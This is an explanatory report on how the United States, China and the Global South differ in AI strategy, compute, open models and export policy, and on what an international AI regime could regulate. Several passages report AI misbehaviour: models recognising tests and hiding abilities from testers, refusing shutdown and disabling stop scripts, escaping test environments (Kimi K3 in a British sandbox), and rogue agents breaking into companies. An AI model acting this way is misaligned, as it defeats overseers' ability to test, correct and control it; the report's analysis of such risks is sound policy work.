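# How the United States, China and the Global South differ on AI, and what this means for international cooperation

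## How do national AI strategies differ, and what would a shared regime regulate?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence and how to get it, including which research to fund, which firms to support or restrict, and what to export or keep at home. The United States stresses leadership in the most advanced AI and exports of American products. China stresses industrial use and models that anyone can download. Most governments in the Global South (the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) stress access, skills and a say in the rules. China counts itself part of the Global South, but it builds advanced AI on a far larger scale than any other member, so its interests differ from theirs.

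The differences matter because some of AI's risks cross borders. An AI system that helps criminals attack power grids, or that escapes its operators' control, could harm countries that had no part in building it. States often manage such problems through an international regime, meaning agreed rules, bodies and procedures, as they do for nuclear material and the ozone layer. No worldwide regime yet sets binding limits on the most capable AI systems.

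### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. To train a model, software runs huge amounts of text and other data through a mathematical network and adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This takes data, engineers and electricity, but above all compute, the processing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

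Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Counting only the final training run leaves out most of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over periods of about a year, with less than a quarter going to final runs. A lab that follows can in principle skip much of the exploration by copying what worked, which would make catching up cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu leave open whether this is so, because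 their sample has only three companies.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, with less than a fifth in all other countries combined. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from firms like these.

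Individual sites show the same imbalance. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard for comparison. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to describe a large Chinese site with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s.

American firms depend on foreign manufacturers, however. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of global AI compute, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and two of the three main makers of the fast memory they use are South Korean. China's alternative is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

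Capability is much less lopsided than hardware. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one index, and by that index every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Yet Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. So China has perhaps a seventh of the American compute and a lag that one counts in months. Nobody else is close. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, with a single one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. (The list is a curated one, so the counts are rough.)

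The frontier is out of reach for nearly every other government for now, so the practical question for them is diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, governments and people.

### Renting a model and holding a copy

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. Whoever has the weights, and enough chips to run them, has the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and rents out access through an app or an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests. If a health ministry uses a closed model to summarise patient notes, every note travels to servers that the developer controls or that a cloud company runs for it. The developer can monitor use, refuse some requests and repair a fault for all customers at once. It can also end the service, by choice or because its government orders it to.

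With an open-weight model ("open model" for short), the ministry downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, so the notes stay in the building. The ministry can retrain the model on a local language that no foreign company would support, and no one can take the model away. It usually cannot rebuild the model from scratch, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. This is why specialists avoid calling such models "open source".

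The same facts make open models harder to govern. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and that no one can recall every copy once the weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a Chinese account written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open models itself. They say that after release, a developer cannot watch how people use the model, trace misuse to its source or make anyone install a fix. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safeguards when they retrain a model on ordinary data.

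Open models are free to download, but the largest take a great deal of compute and expertise to run, as Tse and colleagues also note. This limits how much open models help with AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on without another state's permission. An open model removes foreign dependence at only one layer of the AI stack (chips, data centres, cloud services, models, applications). The ministry in the example no longer needs a foreign developer's consent, but it still needs foreign chips.

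A country that chooses an open model gives up little in quality. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber skills in October. This complicates international rules because, if the lag holds, downloadable models will be able to do by next summer most of what closed frontier models can do this December.

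### Five points of difference

The table gives the usual position of each side.

| | United States | China | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier or diffusion | Stay ahead at the frontier | Put AI to work across industry | Diffusion, starting with skills and infrastructure |
| Open or closed models | Best models closed, some open ones | Leading models open | Whatever is affordable and adaptable |
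| Who gets access | Buyers and partners that Washington accepts | Anyone who can download; training for partner countries | Fair access to compute, data and models |
| What "safety" means | Mainly national security | Security and social order as well as technical safety | Inclusion, and institutions able to cope |
| Preferred forum | Coalitions of partners, direct deals | The United Nations and a new body in Shanghai | The United Nations, where every state has a seat |

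*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that Washington is racing China to build the most advanced AI and missing a second race to get AI widely adopted. On this account, African developers choose a model based on how affordable and accessible it is and how much control it leaves them. A lead of a few months on benchmarks does little for any of these. Open models suit these developers, so *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) treats such models as part of a contest for influence. At the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community to cooperate on models, applications and training (CKGSB Knowledge, *China's AI push to the Global South*, 2026).

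"Safety" is the most misleading of the five, because all sides use the word. Bengio and colleagues focus on dangers from frontier AI, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls fair access to compute essential. The usual Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Three delegations can therefore sign a statement supporting safe AI without agreeing on much.

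The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, in December 2025. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), published by a Chinese state outlet, reports that WAICO has 29 founding members and quotes Xi's line that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is less optimistic about the same period. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO resolves the complaint in Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

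The table is only a rough guide, because it leaves out disagreement within each column. OpenAI and Meta have both published open models, so "closed" describes the best American products, not American industry as a whole. The United States also works on diffusion. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes a US-sponsored class in Burkina Faso learning digital skills on American technology, while trainees from Indonesia and Laos study automation in Suzhou. In China, Tse and colleagues praise openness at length but add that its benefits do not settle whether a developer should release any particular frontier model.

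The third column is the loosest grouping. It puts Burkina Faso beside India, a middle power (a country with economic or technical weight but no leading frontier lab), and Gulf states with money to spend on data centres. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) counts India and the Gulf states among the suppliers from which other developing countries can now choose. The 29 founding members are also only a small part of a group of well over a hundred countries.

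### The rungs of cooperation

What a shared regime would regulate depends on how far states are prepared to go. From the weakest commitment to the strongest, they could talk, warn each other of incidents, share science, adopt common testing standards, ban particular uses, and limit capability. The stronger the commitment, the more a government gives up by complying and the more it loses if another government doesn't comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar progression, which begins with a joint US-Chinese declaration and some transparency and later brings in other states. It presents this as one possible path, not a recommendation.

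Talks require almost nothing of either side. Officials learn what the other side fears and whom to call, and if the talks are insincere, each side loses only some time.

To issue an incident warning, a government has to admit that something has gone wrong, perhaps in a system it is proud of or would rather keep secret. The government receiving the warning has to believe it is honest, and when no warning comes, it cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other government is hiding an incident. Open models add to the difficulty because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never hear of an accident.

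Scientific cooperation can begin with published work, which is easy to share. The report by Bengio and colleagues had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its list includes China, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, which surely made cooperation easier. Cooperation is harder when the useful results are unpublished. A method for finding software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so a government that shares it is trusting the recipient's intentions.

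Common testing standards go further because someone has to act on the results. States would agree which dangerous abilities to test for, how to test, and what result should delay a release. Each would then rely on tests it did not run, and would reveal something about its best models. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even an honest tester may miss a dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues hold that open models need a wider margin of safety, because their developers cannot add protections after release. A standard built on that principle would be politically difficult, because it would be strictest for open releases, which China favours and many poorer countries rely on.

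A ban on a particular use forbids one thing a state might do with an AI capability but leaves the capability in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. This promise is hard to check because such attacks are secret and the victim may never prove who was behind them. Still, states sometimes make such promises without any checking. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, before any of the more modest rungs was secure. The ladder therefore ranks commitments by how much trust they need to work, and governments may well sign them out of order.

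A capability limit is an agreed ceiling on how powerful an AI system may be, or on the compute used to train it. Most proposals use compute, since chips are physical objects and a model's abilities are hard to predict. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap and points out that it would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. The spending figures from Denain and Wu suggest that a cap that counted only the final training run would also not limit most of a lab's research.

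Cheating would do the most harm under a cap on training runs, because a country that kept to the cap while its rival secretly ignored it could lose a seven-month lead before it noticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verification, or how the parties check on each other, as a condition of any such limit. Verification requires each country to let its rival learn where its data centres are and something of what happens inside them. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China start by voluntarily exchanging this kind of information, along with what their unreleased systems can do. This would give each side practice in disclosure and a better idea of how close the other was to something dangerous.

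States have accepted intrusion on this scale before, by freely joining treaties that let international inspectors visit nuclear plants. Finke attributes this to a strong belief at the time that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and he expects governments that feel the same about AI to worry less about sovereignty. If he is right, the most intrusive inspections depend on how much governments fear AI as well as on the quality of the inspectors' instruments. Governments whose main complaint is that they have too little AI are far from that level of fear.

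## What does the United States want from AI?

President Donald Trump's administration wants American companies to stay ahead in frontier AI and other countries to rely on their products. The fullest statement of this policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In practice, this means less regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports to allies alongside controls on rivals. The plan also backs American open models, partly because foreign firms and universities might build on them.

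Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said AI would alter the global balance of power and that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. A government that thinks this way sees a limit on AI capabilities as a loss of security, whatever dangers the limit might prevent.

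Trump's orders in 2026 added to this policy more than they changed it. One of them, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 29 September, replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers use "superintelligence", in one word, for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, but the official term also covers much less capable systems, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still say "AI".

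### How the exports programme works

On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed the order behind the American AI Exports Program, now the American SI Exports Program. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), says that American "technologies, standards, and governance models" should spread worldwide. It is also meant to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

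To assemble a package, companies form a consortium under an American lead company, the "anchor member", and offer something at each of five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as farming or health care. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the detailed conditions, including a target that at least 51% of the value of the hardware come from manufacturing in the United States. The target is demanding because the industry relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but the Commerce Department can accept a package that misses it.

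The conditions on China are tighter. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A package cannot contain a Chinese open model either, even if an American company installs and maintains it.

In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. A French model could go into a package for France, but not into one for Senegal. This exception offers some benefit to middle powers with their own AI companies, but little to countries that have none.

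The order directs existing agencies to offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies, but it creates no new fund to pay for any of this. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates the agencies, and IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* names the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation among them. Each lender applies its own standards. The International Trade Administration warns applicants that official selection does not guarantee financing or an export licence.

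Suppose a health ministry wants software that summarises patient notes. An American commercial officer could show it a menu of approved packages, and the ministry could buy a full package or only the layers it lacks. If it chose one, the deal would get a faster export-control review and priority in referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The ministry would gain a complete system and perhaps a cheaper loan, but it would still need Washington's permission for the chips.

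Companies were keen to join the US AI export program. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counts 78 applications by the 30 June deadline. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times what officials had expected, and that they worried about a shortage of staff. The Commerce Department had planned to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, but it did not name the first 33 consortia until 16 November. They include 19 anchor companies, among them Microsoft and IBM. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection brings government support but is not an export contract.

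No sales seem to have been made through the programme yet. On 30 November a second route opened for companies pursuing a particular deal, which need to offer only the layers the buyer wants. This is probably closer to how most governments buy technology.

Meanwhile, large exports are going ahead by other means. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a U.S.-Qatar agreement to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres that American companies will operate there. Like earlier deals in the Gulf, the agreement has conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

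*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Qatar, for example, can buy chips without help, so the programme would achieve more by winning over a poorer government that would otherwise choose Chinese technology or go without. The April conditions do favour proposals for markets where American support could change the buyer's choice.

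### The case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and central control.

The Action Plan gives more specific reasons. It says international bodies have promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct that do not fit American values. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

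The objection that regulation is slow and burdensome could apply to any worldwide body, especially for a technology that changes every few months. The objection to Chinese influence is about who writes the rules, and would no longer apply if Americans wrote them. The exports order is meant to spread American rules, and the International Trade Administration says it wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". So the administration accepts that AI will need standards that cross borders, but wants them to spread through sales and partnerships, where other states cannot outvote it. Self-interest is also a factor, since the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and would give up the most under a cap.

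The United States is more open to direct agreements with China. In a speech in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Washington can therefore pursue basic forms of cooperation outside the United Nations, but most countries are not part of those talks.

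### What Washington does about safety

The federal testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Labs work with it voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model.

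CAISI is also responsible for opposing foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an office that defends American companies abroad can also test models neutrally. Anyone negotiating shared testing standards would have to answer that question.

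In June 2026 the administration moved further towards oversight with an order that asks labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

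The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework focuses on hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies. The White House withheld the document, the measures it would use and the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

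Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed hacking test could teach people how to hack. But if no measures are published, outsiders cannot tell what result would count as dangerous, and other governments cannot adopt the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

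On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its terms as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to prevent their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police safety.

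The accord is only "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. It leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. For now, a company could ignore both the 30-day review and the accord without breaking any rule in either.

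### Divisions at home

Trump himself has gone back and forth on how cautious to be about AI. In September he agreed to the alert system with President Xi Jinping, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The accord with the six companies dates from the same month. In early December, Giella reports, he said the technology "might be too super" and called for a little care.

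His departments disagree too, at least over chips. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that somebody else wrote their rules, so the bureau seems to be distancing itself from this one.

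Eight days later, the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal as its own achievement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for many chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, all possible customers for the exports programme. Foreign buyers may be unsure which department represents US policy.

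In Congress, the sharpest opposition comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the ban would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said he had a narrower goal for the next Congress, to ban AI that builds better AI.

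Public opinion lies between the positions of the president and the two sponsors. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and about 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. These results suggest that a president who negotiated limits would find some public support for them at home, though they fall far short of support for a ban.

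### Is leadership a safety policy?

Supporters of the administration's approach can argue that leading at the frontier helps keep AI safe. The country with the best models sees new dangers first, and its government can inspect those models before anyone else has them. Trump could bring the heads of the main frontier labs to lunch at the White House, which he could not have done if the labs were in China. A developer that is well ahead can also delay a release without being overtaken.

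*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this last point mathematically. In the model, each team can move faster by giving up some safety, and the winner may cause a disaster if it was careless. A team that knows it has a big lead can be careful without falling behind. But the more the teams fear losing to each other, the less cautious they are.

The model therefore supports the case for a lead but weighs against much of the rhetoric around it. David Fogel, a Commerce official who promotes the exports programme, calls AI "a race America has to win". If Chinese officials believe the same about China, each side has a reason to take less care, and an American promise of unchallenged dominance gives Chinese officials more reason to believe they have to win. The race also shrinks the lead that was supposed to allow for caution, because the country behind speeds up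 too.

A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety. The administration has asked for a voluntary 30-day review, which would use up about a seventh of America's seven-month lead over China. There may be room for a longer review, especially when a model does badly in testing. But in September Trump said he was not adding guardrails because he wanted to preserve the lead, and that reasoning would rule out giving up any of it, however large it was.

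## What does China want from AI?

China's leaders want AI in use throughout the economy, with Chinese companies supplying as much of it as possible and the state able to control the results. Their main policy for this is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. China's strategy relies less on being first than the American one does, because a factory gains from a model that is good enough for the job even if an American lab has a better one.

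### Targets and tools

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry (including farming and services), consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for China to become a "smart society" by 2035, but sets no numerical target for this.

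The State Council's 90% target for 2030 applies only to AI agents and to devices such as phones, cars and robots, and the policy gives no formula for calculating it. China could probably get close by selling almost everyone a phone with an AI assistant, even if its steel mills used no more AI than they do now. Journalists often make the target sound bigger than it is. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), for example, describes it as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy.

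The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, makes AI Plus part of China's overall economic programme until 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

Some of the support is financial. In the same forum, Charles Sun describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% discount when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese bid of 120 yuan would count as 96 and beat a foreign bid of 100. Sun also mentions reports that energy subsidies have halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips, which gives companies a financial reason to use those chips without requiring them to.

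The government also wants more control over where data centres go. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor, explains that local officials had raced to build them, often without checking whether the grid could cope or anyone needed the capacity. Under the plan, as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates it, central planners will coordinate construction and match spare computing power to users across the country. Schaefer sees this as a response to American export controls, since the state can do little to speed up chip engineering but can stop scarce chips from sitting idle.

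China tests new uses of AI in local trials first. It has more than 30 national pilot bases, according to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Companies use these bases to try out applications under working conditions, and successful applications can become standards for others to adopt. An industrial software company is building a base in Jinan, with plans for 20 demonstrations of AI in product design, production control and management.

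Manufacturing is under the most pressure to change. City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere* reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, called "AI + Manufacturing" a mandatory goal. A separate policy, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (English version from CSET), calls for 1,000 benchmark companies that others can learn from.

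### What the factories have to show for it

By late 2026 the official numbers on AI adoption in China were impressive but hard to interpret. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, puts AI's penetration rate in key industries above 80%, Xinhua reports. But the industry ministry found that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the middle of the year, according to Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026). The two agencies are presumably counting different things. The higher figure may count an industry if AI is used anywhere in it, while the lower one counts companies. Neither measures the devices and agents in the State Council's targets.

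The ministry's count of smart factories suggests that adoption is widespread but mostly basic. China had more than 56,000 factories at the basic level by mid-2026, but only about 500 at the second-highest level and 15 at the highest.

One successful project is at a factory that makes car headlights, where the Chinese company JAKA Robotics supplied a system for handling bins of parts. After engineers adjusted the system on site, the time per bin fell from 105 seconds to 28. At a trade fair in Shanghai, the company's wheeled humanoid robot did this kind of work in a mock-up. It identified the right object among tightly stacked bins, chose where to grip it and put it in place.

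JAKA also says it cut the time needed to set up its system for a new task from 12 months to 57 days. This may matter more to the national strategy than the speed, because even with capable robots, AI will spread slowly if each new production line takes a year to set up. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, says in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that cost, strict demands on data and reliability, and the variety of production lines are bigger obstacles to AI in manufacturing than weak models.

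However, these are the supplier's own figures, and JAKA gave no error rate or price. The 105 seconds may well be the system's first attempt, not a human worker's speed. The case shows that such systems improve quickly with practice, but it doesn't give a factory owner enough information to decide whether to buy one.

### Is China running a different race?

Many observers believe that the United States is racing to build the most powerful AI while China is racing to use the AI that already exists. Official Chinese documents give this view a good deal of support. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese government's 2026 work report did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only as something to explore. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026)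 finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country that had seven of the 28 smartest language models that March.

Still, the plan is the first consequential national policy document to refer to AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). How much this means depends partly on translation. Costigan points out that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and stresses the range of uses, while American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence, so an official could endorse the Chinese phrase without expecting AI to think like a person.

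The plan's other commitments are harder to explain if China's only goal is diffusion. It includes studies of whether to build ultra-large computing clusters, which a country would hardly need just to put existing models into factories. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced fields. Chorzempa finds the plan strikingly similar to the American one, in that both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development as well as its use.

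Chinese labs have their own ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American frontier models have caused similar problems.

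The idea that China is running a different race describes the government's spending priorities fairly well, but it is wrong if it means that China has stopped competing with the United States at the frontier. It's less clear whether China emphasises diffusion by choice or because it has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Schaefer's account of the data-centre policy suggests that the compute shortage explains at least part of this emphasis. China wanted to lead in AI before the shortage, however. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces AI Plus to a 2017 plan to make China a global AI leader by 2030, which came years before the chip controls.

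Chinese leaders want the option of building the most advanced AI systems as well as wide adoption, so accepting a ceiling on frontier training would mean giving up something they value. If they cared only about adoption, they would lose little, because they could still equip factories with AI. They would also have to consider whether a ceiling would keep China behind the United States.

### What the binding rules cover

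China has no single AI law, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* explains, but a senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that research towards one was speeding up. For now, regulators write a separate rule for each technology or problem as it comes up, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026) lists binding provisions on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, along with general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

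The best-known requirement is registration. A company must file a public generative AI service with the internet regulator if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model must register the app with a local office and show users which model it runs on. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a regular notice of new filings.

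Whether an AI service must be filed in China depends on its influence on the public, not on how capable its model is. A modest chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people must be filed, while a far more capable model that a lab keeps for its own research is exempt. China's procedure is compulsory, unlike the voluntary one in the United States, but it doesn't check for dangerous capabilities.

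China's internet regulation in general reflects concern about public opinion. In the DigiChina forum, Mei Danowski describes the "Qinglang" ("clean and bright") campaigns, which regulators have run since 2016 against misinformation, online abuse and other content they disapprove of. AI companies have to work within the same system.

Other binding rules protect users from deception and dependence. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a requirement that companies label AI-generated content and a national standard for how to do it. Rules on AI services that imitate human personality came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. An earlier draft would have made providers step in when users showed signs of addiction, according to DLA Piper. Since January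 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has also included a general clause that commits the government to better monitoring of AI risks and safety oversight but leaves the details for later.

### Loss of control

Chinese officials have also become more explicit about the danger that people could lose control of AI. In September 2024, a standards committee under the internet regulator published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times, it warned that future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was about threats to human survival.

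The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published by the standards committee TC260 in September 2026, treats several of these dangers as current. It reports that some models have refused to shut down and have disabled the scripts meant to stop them, and that others have hidden their abilities from testers or broken out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might become unable to predict or control the speed and direction of that improvement. Many of these concerns are similar to those of safety researchers in Britain and the United States.

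China's AI safety framework lists export controls as a supply chain risk, because "individual countries" could cut off chips and software. Including them is consistent, since *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security, but it would be awkward in a negotiation. If Chinese delegates put chip controls on the agenda of a safety meeting, their American counterparts would see a trade demand, and the Chinese side could reply that the item has been in its safety framework all along.

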